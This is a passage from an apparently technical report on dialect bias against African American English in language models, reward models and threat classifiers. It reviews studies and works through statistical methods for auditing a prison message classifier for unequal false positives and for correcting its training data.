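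The researchers put an AAE tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability that the next word would be, for example, "lazy". They did the same with an SAE tweet. For pairs of tweets with the same meaning, a word's association with AAE is the average of ln(p_AAE/p_SAE), where p_AAE and p_SAE are the word's probabilities after the AAE and SAE versions. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the SAE version, the result for that pair would be ln 2, or about 0.69. A word doesn't score higher just for being common, because its frequency affects both probabilities and cancels out. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's predictions, so the researchers used nine wordings.

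Every experiment used two sets of tweets. The first had 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each paired with a Standard American English (SAE) version written by a crowd worker. The second was a random sample of AAE and SAE tweets from Blodgett's collection, not matched for meaning. The first set better isolates the effect of dialect, while the second is more realistic because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things.

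Even the matched tweets sometimes differ in more than dialect. In one of the preprint's examples, "I'm finna go to sleep" became "I am finally going to sleep", which misreads "finna". In another, the rewriter replaced the n-word with "guy", so that pair differs by a slur as well as by grammar.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. For GPT4, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting AAE, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A developer who checked only how GPT4 described Black people would have found nothing wrong. For anyone building a threat classifier, "aggressive" is the most worrying of the five words associated with AAE.

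### Convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues also set up two imaginary trials. For the first, they wrote a prompt in which someone was accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as the defendant's statement, and ended with "He should be", "She should be" or "They should be". The researchers then compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and they compared "life" and "death". The tweets were unrelated to either crime.

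A model might give one outcome a higher probability whatever the defendant says, so the researchers divided each outcome's probability by the same outcome's probability when the prompt had no tweet. For example, if "convicted" has a probability of 3% with the tweet and 4% without it, and "acquitted" has 1% in both cases, the ratios are 0.75 and 1, so the decision counts as an acquittal.

Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE defendants and 62.1% of SAE defendants, and chose death for 27.7% and 22.8%.

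| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

T5's vocabulary lacks the two verdict words. The overall conviction rates mostly reflect the six versions of GPT2 and RoBERTa that the researchers tested, so they understate the gaps for GPT3.5 (18 percentage points) and GPT4 (14.5 percentage points).

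The rates themselves mean little because they vary so much between models. The smallest version of GPT2 convicted 37% of AAE defendants and the second-largest convicted 94%, although both were trained on the same data. The difference between dialects is more consistent, with some exceptions. The largest GPT2 convicted speakers of both dialects equally often, and one version each of RoBERTa and T5 sentenced SAE defendants to death more often than AAE defendants.

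When the tweets had the same meaning, the gap was 8.5 points for convictions and 3.0 points for death sentences. When their meanings differed, the gap was 2.7 points for convictions and 8.5 points for death sentences. The conviction gap is therefore good evidence that wording affected the models' judgments, but much of the overall gap in death sentences may come from what the tweets were about.

### Single features and rival explanations

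To find out which parts of AAE mattered, the researchers compared short phrases that differed in one feature. They took the average association score of the adjectives in the stereotypes recorded in 1933 and subtracted the average for the other adjectives. The difference measured how much the AAE form strengthened those stereotypes.

| AAE phrase | SAE phrase | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
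| she be drinking | she's usually drinking | 0.111 |
| she finna help | she's gonna help | 0.070 |
| she been pulling | she's been pulling | 0.062 |
| she parking | she's parking | 0.058 |
| she ain't walking | she isn't walking | 0.054 |
| chattin | chatting | 0.049 |
| she stay writing | she's usually writing | 0.044 |
| she sing | she sings | 0.013 |

A strength of 0.111 means that habitual "be" raised the probability of the stereotypical adjectives by about 12% relative to the others. The effect seems to grow with the number of AAE features in a sentence. In a separate test, sentences with at least three had an average strength of 0.069, compared with 0.029 for sentences with only one.

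The models reacted more strongly to AAE than to two other dialects in a test on stories that software had translated into all three. The strength of the reaction was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, and the last figure was small enough to be due to chance. The Southern phrase "fixin to" had about half the effect of the related word "finna".

To test whether the models react to anything that looks like a mistake, the researchers altered a quarter of the words in the SAE tweets at random, by adding, deleting or replacing letters or whole words. The altered tweets had a strength of 0.048, compared with 0.097 for real AAE tweets, even though the altered ones were much harder for the models to predict. "He am going", an error that isn't part of AAE, had no detectable effect.

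These tests show that a general bias against non-standard text can't be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it, since random damage to text produced half the effect of AAE. Hofmann and colleagues reply that some of the damage looks like AAE, for instance when it deletes "is" or the last letter of "going". The tests also used only GPT2, RoBERTa and T5, and measured adjectives rather than verdicts, so it is unclear whether the same explanation holds for the larger conviction gaps in GPT3.5 and GPT4.

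### Size and human feedback

Bigger models predicted AAE text better, but their stereotypes about its speakers were no weaker. Between the smallest and largest versions, stereotype strength rose from 0.005 to 0.113 for T5 and from 0.118 to 0.166 for RoBERTa, and hardly changed for GPT2 (0.087 and 0.089). GPT3.5, by far the largest model compared, had the highest strength, 0.187.

The researchers also looked at human feedback, a stage of training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it towards the answers people prefer. They compared GPT3.5 with GPT3, an earlier model trained without this stage, by how favourable each model's top five adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

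| Prompt | GPT3, no human feedback | GPT3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names Black people | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Quotes AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback greatly improved the descriptions of Black people but made no detectable difference to the adjectives associated with AAE. The gap between the two grew, which makes the dialect bias easier to overlook.

### An alibi told in two dialects

People also judge speakers by their dialect, though the evidence is more mixed. In *Dialect on Trial*, King, Vaughn and Dunbar (2022) asked a Black professor from California to record a two-minute account of his weekend, resembling an alibi, once in AAE and once in SAE. He said "I went to the grocery store" in the SAE recording and "I had went to the grocery store" in the AAE recording (King 2024, *African American English and the Legal Consequences of Speaking a Stigmatized Variety*).

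Each of 116 students heard one version without being told anything about the speaker. Those who heard the AAE version were more likely to think he was Black, had less education and was involved in a gang. His dialect made no difference to how credible or trustworthy he seemed. Hofmann and colleagues, who include King, cite the experiment as showing that he seemed less trustworthy when he spoke AAE, but King and colleagues report no such effect in their abstract.

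The design may understate the effect of dialect, because most listeners thought the speaker was Black whichever version they heard. His voice may have evoked some of the same stereotypes in both versions. A transcript doesn't include the speaker's voice, so changing AAE to SAE can remove a language model's main clue to race.

Dialect affects verdicts even less predictably. Kurinec (2019) gave mock jurors the summary of a criminal case with a recording of a witness or defendant. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, jurors were more likely to convict the defendant if he spoke standard English. Across the cases, however, AAE led to worse opinions of the speaker, and worse opinions were associated with more guilty verdicts. When the evidence favoured the defence, jurors who correctly identified the defendant's race and dialect convicted the AAE speaker more often. *Sounding Black*, a study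 of how people react to Black speakers' voices, likewise reports that earlier mock trials found harsher judgments of non-standard speakers only in some circumstances.

### Tests of newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the same 2,019 matched tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. AAE tweets scored worse on traits including intelligence, politeness and articulateness, and higher on aggression.

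The differences were larger when the model received both versions of a tweet together. This could matter for a system that ranks flagged messages so that staff read the most serious first, because ranking involves comparison. In other versions of LLaMA, however, presenting the tweets together did not consistently increase the bias.

Telling the models which tweet was in AAE made the ratings even more unequal. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues had found that GPT4 described Black people favourably when a prompt named them. The results may differ because Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect rather than a race. Training that discourages insults about Black people might not discourage low ratings for a text labelled as non-standard English.

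Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared dialect with stated identity more directly. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the request was written in SAE, AAE or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

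The models refused more often when users said they were Black. They almost never refused requests written in African American English or Singlish, and the answers they gave were closer to the original Wikipedia text than their answers to Standard American English requests. These dialect answers were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to words that name a group but not to the way the group writes. If so, a developer can't test a classifier for dialect bias by adding "I'm Black" to a message.

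This study measures how models answer a user, not what they conclude about the user. It is also weaker evidence about dialect than its 24,000 responses suggest, because every AAE request used the same sentence, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The researchers wrote it with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic guidelines instead of collecting requests from AAE speakers. The results could depend on "Yo" or the casual tone as much as on AAE.

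Newer models still have difficulty with the dialect itself. Yang tested models including GPT-5.5 on mathematics, logic, planning and algorithm problems and found that they reasoned less well when the problems were in AAE. In a comparison using nine smaller models, AAE reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random spelling errors and similar changes reduced it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. A model that misunderstands a message may misclassify it even if it has no negative association with the writer.

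Yang also calculated how training on each text would change the parameters of nine models. The SAE and AAE versions of the same problem should change them in nearly the same direction. But the average similarity between the two changes was 0.35, where 1 means the same direction, while two unrelated SAE problems scored 0.57. This suggests that training a classifier on harmless messages in SAE may do little to teach it that the same messages are harmless in AAE, though Yang didn't train any models to test this.

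Studies of other dialects suggest that race may not fully explain the bias. Kondapally and colleagues cite research in which language models attached more negative traits to speakers of some German dialects than to speakers of Standard German. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends matched guise probing to varieties including Nigerian Standard English, to separate the effects of race and prestige. Nigerian Standard English is a useful test because it has high status in Nigeria, where educated people use it in formal settings. A model that penalised AAE but not Nigerian Standard English would be reacting to more than the race of a typical speaker.

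### Reward models

A language model learns to give the answers that its reward model scores highly, so a reward model that favoured SAE could pass its bias on to every classifier built from that language model.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models and found them slightly less accurate on AAE. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the reward model gave its higher score to a refusal when asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but to an answer that supplied a PIN when asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

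The 17 reward models also scored the same text in both dialects. When software had translated the text into AAE, all 17 gave higher scores to the SAE version. With texts that people had written, mostly tweets, six models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from awkward translation. AAE-speaking linguistics students gave one of the translation tools 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The tweets were also an imperfect test, because reward models normally score an answer to a question and the tweets had no question.

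When the question was in AAE, all 17 reward models scored an SAE answer above an AAE one. AAE speakers wouldn't necessarily object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

Yang's more recent test of ten reward models found no general penalty for AAE. Each model scored the same problem with the same correct answer, once in each dialect. Eight scored one dialect detectably higher, but which one depended on the task. On average, the models scored SAE higher on algorithm problems and AAE higher on logic and planning. All the differences were small. When Yang presented single words without context, words found only in the AAE texts scored higher than those found only in the SAE texts.

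Reward models therefore don't seem to be a simple source of prejudice against AAE. Their preferences are also too inconsistent to correct a bias that a language model has already learned.

### From a probability to a flag

Hofmann and colleagues oppose using language models as judges. They chose an unrealistic task, a trial in which the only evidence is an unrelated tweet, to see whether dialect could affect a decision when nothing else should. Leaving out all relevant evidence probably exaggerates the effect. A stated time and place for an attack gives a classifier much stronger grounds for a decision than the grammar of the message does.

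The verdicts also don't show how much the underlying probabilities changed. The researchers counted whichever outcome had the higher adjusted probability, so a narrow lead counted as much as an overwhelming one. The 14.5-point gap in GPT4's convictions could therefore come from slight shifts in many close cases. A classifier with a threshold can also turn a slight shift into a different outcome. The AAE tweets had an average stereotype strength of about 0.1 in the three older models. If a shift of that size carried over to the total in the imaginary threat classifier, the score of the basketball message in SAE would rise from 0.45 to 0.475, still below the threshold of 0.5, but a message that started at 0.49 would cross it.

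The evidence is also less varied than the number of studies suggests. Hofmann, Kondapally, Mire and Yang all used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets in at least some tests, so a faulty rewrite could affect all four studies. Software rules or researchers produced most of the other AAE texts. Dorn's study of anger, described earlier, avoided both problems and still found a bias against AAE. Detecting anger is also much closer to what a threat classifier does than choosing a sentence for a murderer is.

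None of the four studies fine-tuned a language model on police or court labels, so the effect of such training on an inherited bias is unknown. It could weaken or strengthen the bias, depending on how much AAE appeared in the examples labeled harmless.

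## Testing a classifier for unequal false positives

Studies of toxicity classifiers and language models can't show how a particular classifier trained on criminal-justice records will behave, so that classifier needs its own test. For example, a prison system might train a classifier to find threats in messages between prisoners and people outside. Its positive examples might be messages that staff had recorded as threats, and its negative examples a random sample of the rest. To find out whether it wrongly flags messages in African American English (AAE) more often than messages in Standard American English (SAE), an auditor would test it at the threshold the prison uses.

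### Counting false positives

The simplest test is to run the classifier on innocent messages in each dialect and compare the shares it flags. We assume for now that the auditor knows which messages are innocent and which dialect each one is in.

The number of messages needed from each group depends on the false positive rates, p₁ and p₂, that the auditor wants to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

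The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 innocent messages per group. The earlier figure for grooming chats comes from the same calculation. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 23,500 messages per group.

Suppose the classifier flags 23 of 2,300 innocent SAE messages and 46 of 2,300 innocent AAE messages. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.7 points. If the auditor had used only 300 messages per group and found 3 and 6 flags, the interval would run from −0.9 to 2.9 points. That result would be compatible with both no bias and a large bias, so the auditor should publish the interval rather than just calling the difference "not significant".

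The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, which they won't be if a few people wrote most of them. If each writer supplies m messages and the flags on one writer's messages have a correlation of ρ, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many messages. With ten messages per writer and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, or about 4,400 messages from 440 writers in each group. The auditor also has to allow for this correlation in the confidence interval, for example by repeatedly resampling whole writers from the data and measuring how much the gap varies.

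Comparing five dialects with one another takes ten tests, one for each pair. If the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one showed a "significant" gap by luck. The auditor can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair. The report should also give the direction of each gap, which the bail study in Uttar Pradesh did not. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a measure that finds the largest gap between any two groups and keeps its sign.

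### The same message in two dialects

A gap in false positive rates between two collections of messages could come from their topics as well as their dialects. To isolate the effect of dialect, the auditor can score pairs of messages that say the same thing in different dialects.

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 innocent messages, each written in both dialects. The classifier flags both versions of 8 messages, only the AAE version of 12, and only the SAE version of 2, so the false positive rates are again 2% and 1%. The usual method, McNemar's test, uses only the 14 messages flagged in just one version, because the rest provide no evidence about which dialect is flagged more often. If dialect made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to be flagged in either version, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. With 1,000 unrelated messages in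 each dialect, the same two rates would not have differed significantly at the 5% level.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used this design to test filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model translated 2,400 harmless requests into five dialects. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the Standard American English versions, 32.4% of the African American English versions and 43.8% of the Chicano English versions. Compared with Standard American English, its false positive rate was almost the same for Indian English and lower for Jamaican English.

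To check whether a filter was reacting to unfamiliar text in general, Kim and colleagues also added random typing errors to the SAE requests, enough to change each text's numerical representation as much as the dialect had. Errors matched to the effect of AAE changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by only 0.03 percentage points, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the gap.

The wording of the translations might still explain part of the difference. In one pair, "dynamic jump trick" became "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the filter's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. "Sick" is slang for "impressive" here, but it isn't specific to AAE, and a crude filter could raise the score because of it. The researchers had a second model translate every request back into SAE and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity. But this check can miss a word added in the first translation if the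 second model removes it.

Human translators introduce distortions too. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined the matched tweets that Hofmann and several later teams used. The crowd workers who wrote the SAE versions were told to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and spell out abbreviations, so the two versions differ in formality as well as dialect. The workers were supposed to keep swear words other than the n-word, but in more than 10% of pairs the AAE tweet contained more swearing than its SAE version. A threat classifier could score the two versions differently because of that difference alone.

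Harvey and colleagues consider texts from people who speak the dialect the best solution. If that is too expensive, they recommend software that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, and they advise against language models, which tend to exaggerate dialects. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared AAE written by three models with native speakers' interviews and tweets, and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. A test with such text could overstate the bias that real writers face. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which artificial AAE understated the effects of the real dialect, so an auditor can't assume that artificial text will err in a particular direction.

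The same paper has the largest set of pairs based on real AAE, built from 17,479 tweets. A language model translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE. If a classifier treats the original and the back-translation alike but the SAE version differently, the difference is less likely to come from a change of meaning in translation. The researchers tested six language models that labelled each tweet positive, negative or neutral. They kept only tweets where the original and the back-translation got the same label and native speakers found the back-translation natural. The models still gave the SAE version a different label in 13% to 48% of cases. Translation errors seemed to explain only a small part of the original disagreement. The check is less able to rule out formality as the cause, because translating a text back into AAE may make it informal again.

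For the prison classifier, the auditor could start with real messages in African American English, ask fluent speakers to write equally informal versions in Standard American English, and have other speakers check the pairs. Both versions should contain similar numbers of typing errors. Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave weaker answers to non-standard dialects, and that typing errors made those answers worse.

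Matched pairs can also miss a real problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models on HateCheck sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. Most of the apparent differences in false positives between groups disappeared, because they had come mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. People who use those words would still have their harmless messages flagged. An auditor who writes every pair by translating SAE messages into AAE might likewise include no friendly uses of the n-word, although they could cause many of the false positives in practice.

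The auditor therefore needs both kinds of test. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), a study of search systems, combines artificial pairs with real but unmatched queries and relies on results that appear in both. If the prison classifier shows a gap only in the unmatched messages, the auditor should examine the content of those messages before deciding whether the classifier is biased.

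Both tests should also cover real threats. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless requests in SAE and an even smaller share in AAE, so it appeared to treat AAE speakers fairly. But it detected only 26.9% of harmful requests in AAE, compared with 30.0% in SAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that the language a system understands worst can appear to be treated best if researchers publish only false positives. A prison classifier that couldn't process AAE at all might never flag a harmless AAE message, but it would leave people who receive threats in AAE unprotected.

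### New writers, prisons and sources

A classifier can do well on messages from people whose writing was in its training data. The Texas classifier of gang-related tweets lost half its recall when the researchers tested it on a different circle of people. The auditor should test the prison classifier first on prisoners whose messages were all kept out of training, then on entire prisons kept out in the same way, and finally on messages from another source, such as phones instead of tablets.

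Each of these tests needs its own false positive rates by dialect, because the gap between dialects can widen even if average performance hardly changes. Suppose most of the harmless AAE in the training data came from a prison in Chicago. The classifier may have learned that Chicago expressions are innocent without learning the same about those used in Houston. If 5% of the messages in a Houston test were in AAE, an increase in their false positive rate from 1% to 4% would add only 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate.

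If developers train a classifier on one version of a message in a matched pair, the other version is no longer a fair test. As a precaution, Kim and colleagues kept all the translations of each request together, either in the training data or in the test data, when they trained their own filters.

The auditor should also report separate results for people outside the prison. They may write differently from prisoners, and prisoners may have written most of the labeled messages. A false positive may also put a relative under suspicion for the first time.

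### Looking inside the classifier

Error rates can show that a gap exists but not what causes it. In a logistic classifier, the auditor can list the words with the largest weights and check whether any are typical of African American English (AAE). In a neural network, the auditor can hide one word at a time and see how the output changes, as Zhong and colleagues did with the Chicago tweets.

A high weight on "finna" would be a good reason for further tests, but it wouldn't prove bias. People who use the word might use it more often in threats than in harmless messages. A list with no AAE words near the top wouldn't prove fairness either. Ten features of the dialect with weights of 0.07 each would add 0.7 to the total of a message that contained them all, as much as the single weight in the earlier arrest example. Matched pairs would detect their combined effect.

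The auditor could also repeat Yang's test, which identified a text's dialect from a model's internal activations. But success would show only that the activations contain information about dialect. The network may use that information to interpret a sentence without using it to score threats.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* computed a "dialect direction" by averaging the differences between a model's activations for AAE and SAE versions of the same texts. In the language model Phi-4, for example, adding this direction to the activations raised the share of pairs that received the same sentiment label from 74% to 86%. An auditor could shift the activations for innocent SAE messages towards AAE and see whether their threat scores rose. However, the direction might also reflect formality or swearing, since it comes from translated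 pairs with the faults described above.

If the classifier is a language model that explains its decisions, the auditor can compare its explanations too. Wang and Song did this for 30 sentence templates in which the model Hy4 Preview missed hatred of women. In 22 of them, the model described the remark as personal or not aimed at a group, but described the same words about another group as an attack on that group. The researchers treat such explanations as a record of the model's stated standard, without assuming that they reveal how it reached its decision. If the prison classifier called a phrase a joke in SAE and a threat in AAE, that would be useful evidence of a double standard, even if the stated reason wasn't the real one.

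### When the test labels are biased

The hardest problem is that the auditor may not know which messages are innocent. If the test labels come from the same staff as the training labels, they can contain the same mistakes.

Suppose the auditor has 10,000 messages in each dialect, and 100 in each dialect are real threats. Staff labelled all the threats correctly, but they also misread 100 innocent AAE messages as threats. The classifier learned from similar labels, so it flags 90 of those 100 innocent messages.

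| | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent messages | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Innocent messages mislabelled "threat" | 100 | 0 |
| Mislabelled messages flagged | 90 | 0 |
| Other innocent messages flagged | 98 | 99 |
| Measured false positive rate | 98/9,800 = 1.0% | 99/9,900 = 1.0% |
| True false positive rate | 188/9,900 = 1.9% | 99/9,900 = 1.0% |

The measured false positive rates are equal, but an innocent AAE message is almost twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent SAE message. The audit misses this because it counts the 90 repeated mistakes as correct flags. Measured precision is even more misleading, because it makes the AAE flags look more reliable. If the classifier finds 80 of the 100 real threats in each dialect, its measured precision is 63% for AAE and 45% for SAE, but the true precision for AAE is 30%. A larger sample would make the wrong estimates look more certain without correcting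 them.

Staff may also miss threats. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how far missing labels could change an audit's conclusions. Their method is a sensitivity analysis, which replaces one doubtful assumption with a range of possible ones. Let N be the number of messages labelled innocent, F the number of those that the classifier flags, and h the number that are really unnoticed threats. The true false positive rate must then lie in this range:

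(F − h)/(N − h) ≤ true rate ≤ F/(N − h)

The lower limit applies if the classifier flagged every unnoticed threat, because those flags were correct, and the upper limit applies if it flagged none.

Suppose that staff in another prison mislabelled no innocent messages but overlooked 50 threats in SAE, perhaps because they read SAE less suspiciously. Of the 9,900 SAE messages labelled innocent, the classifier flags 99. The measured false positive rate is 1.0%, but the true rate could be from 49/9,850 to 99/9,850, or 0.5% to 1.0%, depending on how many of the overlooked threats were flagged. If the true AAE rate is 1.0%, innocent AAE messages could be up to twice as likely to be flagged as innocent SAE messages.

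This formula assumes that nobody labelled an innocent message a threat, so it doesn't cover the case in the table, but similar reasoning does. If staff mislabelled 100 innocent AAE messages as threats, the true AAE false-positive rate is between 98/9,900 (1.0%) and 198/9,900 (2.0%).

Fogliato and colleagues applied their analysis to risk scores that predict whether an offender will be arrested again. One of them, COMPAS, seemed well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. Just 20 white defendants with the same score could overturn that finding if they had reoffended without being caught. A score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk from white offenders. That apparent bias could disappear if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

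These are extreme cases, because the researchers made few assumptions about who escapes arrest. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which extends the method to other kinds of bias, warns that unrealistic ones can create a false sense of security.

The auditor can replace some of the assumptions with evidence by having other people relabel a sample of the messages. These people should be fluent in the dialect, see enough of the conversation to understand each message, and not know the original label or the classifier's score.

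Checking a random sample would be an inefficient way to find the labelling mistakes in the table. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested ways to audit the labels on 30,908 images, 8.1% of which were mislabelled. Its methods typically needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to estimate that share to within two percentage points. Staff mislabelled only 1% of the AAE messages in the table, so a margin of two points would be too wide to be useful.

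Relabeling every message that the classifier flagged would be more efficient. In this example, that means reading 447 messages (268 in AAE and 179 in SAE), which would reveal the 90 hidden false positives. The auditor could then estimate the true false positive rates closely, because nearly all the other messages are innocent and a few wrong labels among them would hardly change the total number of innocent messages. The readers should also receive some unflagged messages, so that they don't assume every message is suspicious. Estimating how many threats the classifier missed would require many more unflagged messages.

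Software can also search for suspicious labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that can detect when labels are worse for one group, but presents its results as signs of possible bias, not estimates of the error rate. A small set of carefully checked labels provides more direct confirmation.

Relabelling only partly solves the problem because the new readers can also be wrong. In the Chicago study, local experts saw aggression that students had missed, but still disagreed about many tweets. Sometimes only the people in the conversation know whether a message was a threat. The auditor should calculate the false positive rates twice, counting the disputed messages first as innocent and then as threats, and publish both results.

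### Deciding who belongs to which group

So far the auditor has known the dialect of every message. In practice, this information has errors of its own.

Self-reports are the best source of data on race, according to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a study of health data. Official records are less reliable because someone else may have filled them in. A prison's records, for example, might contain an officer's guess. The prison may also have no information about the race of people outside it. Even perfect records of race wouldn't identify who writes in African American English (AAE).

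Software can infer dialect from the messages themselves, as Blodgett's model does for tweets, but it may work badly on other kinds of text. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran that model on a large collection of web pages and asked native speakers to check a sample. The speakers found features of AAE in only 23% of the texts that the model rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names. AAE was very rare in the collection, so even a low error rate could make most of the model's AAE labels wrong. The model might do better in a prison where many people write in AAE, but the auditor would have to check.

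Random sorting errors make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true false positive rates are 2% for AAE and 1% for SAE. If only 60% of the messages sorted as AAE are AAE, and 5% of those sorted as SAE are actually AAE, the measured rates will be 1.6% and 1.05%. The measured gap is then 0.55 percentage points instead of 1, and the auditor needs about 6,800 messages per group to detect it instead of 2,300.

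Errors that aren't random can instead exaggerate the gap. If the dialect model relies on the n-word to recognise AAE and the word also raises the threat classifier's score, the messages labelled AAE will include too many of those most likely to be flagged.

Auditors who lack data on race often infer it from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, takes the probability of each race given a person's surname and adjusts it for the share of each racial group that lives in the person's area. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared inferred race with voters' self-reported race in a study of car insurance prices in North Carolina. Wrong guesses mix the groups, which tends to shrink the measured disparity. But the errors also varied with the racial make-up and wealth of an area, which could make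 a disparity look larger.

*ℓBISG* (2026) shows mathematically that auditors add another error if they assign each person to the most probable group. Someone with a 60% chance of being Black then counts entirely as Black. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) instead uses the probabilities as weights, so this person would have a weight of 0.6 in the Black group and a total of 0.4 across the other groups.

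Using probabilities doesn't remove all the bias, however. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that the standard estimates are biased unless race makes no further difference to the outcome once surname, address and other known facts are taken into account. That condition would fail in the case the prison auditor is looking for, where the classifier penalises AAE and so may flag a Black writer more often than a white neighbour with the same surname.

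Geography alone is an even cruder proxy for race. An auditor might count everyone from areas that are at least 80% Black as Black and ignore Black writers from mixed areas. If people in the mostly Black areas use more AAE than Black writers elsewhere, the audit will overstate the gap for Black writers as a whole. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that such cut-offs can also understate a gap, depending on how outcomes vary within and between areas.

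The prison auditor can avoid much of this error by having fluent speakers mark the dialect of each message while they check whether it is a threat, since 2,300 messages per group are few enough for people to read. The auditor would then use software mainly to find likely AAE messages, and should add some randomly chosen messages so that the sample isn't limited to the most obvious examples of the dialect.

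## Changing the training data and the model

Suppose an audit finds that the prison's threat classifier flags innocent messages in African American English (AAE) twice as often as innocent messages in Standard American English (SAE). The remedy depends on the cause. If the innocent training examples came from the wrong people, the developers need different examples. If staff misread AAE messages as threats, the developers need different labels. If the classifier relies on dialect even with good data, the developers can change how they train it or what information it receives. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on toxicity data, and no published test appears to have used a classifier trained on police, court or prison records.

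### Matching the innocent examples

In the earlier example of sampling mismatch, 60% of the convicted authors used a dialect, compared with 10% of the comparison authors. That gave an odds ratio of 13.5 and a weight of 2.6 on the dialect. Real datasets can be as lopsided. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) gives figures that imply odds ratios of about 12 and 15 for the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues examined. In the larger collection, annotators labelled 84% of the AAE tweets toxic and 26% of the SAE tweets.

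The most direct remedy is to draw the innocent examples from the same communities as the positive ones. The prison's developers could pair each message recorded as a threat with an innocent message from the same prison, month and messaging service, written by someone who uses the same dialect. The dialect is then equally common among threats and innocent messages, which brings the odds ratio to 1 and the weight to zero. Matching the service and the month also stops the classifier from using clues such as out-of-date slang.

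Developers who can't collect new messages can reweight the old ones, which means making some examples count for more than others during training.

| | Threats | Innocent messages collected | Weight of each | Innocent messages after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 600 | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Not in the dialect | 400 | 900 | 4/9 | 400 |

This also brings the odds ratio to 1, but the unequal weights mean that the 1,000 innocent messages provide only about as much information as 265 equally weighted ones. A wrong label on one of the 100 dialect messages also counts six times. And if none of those 100 messages is about a video game, the classifier still has no example of a harmless "finna kill him".

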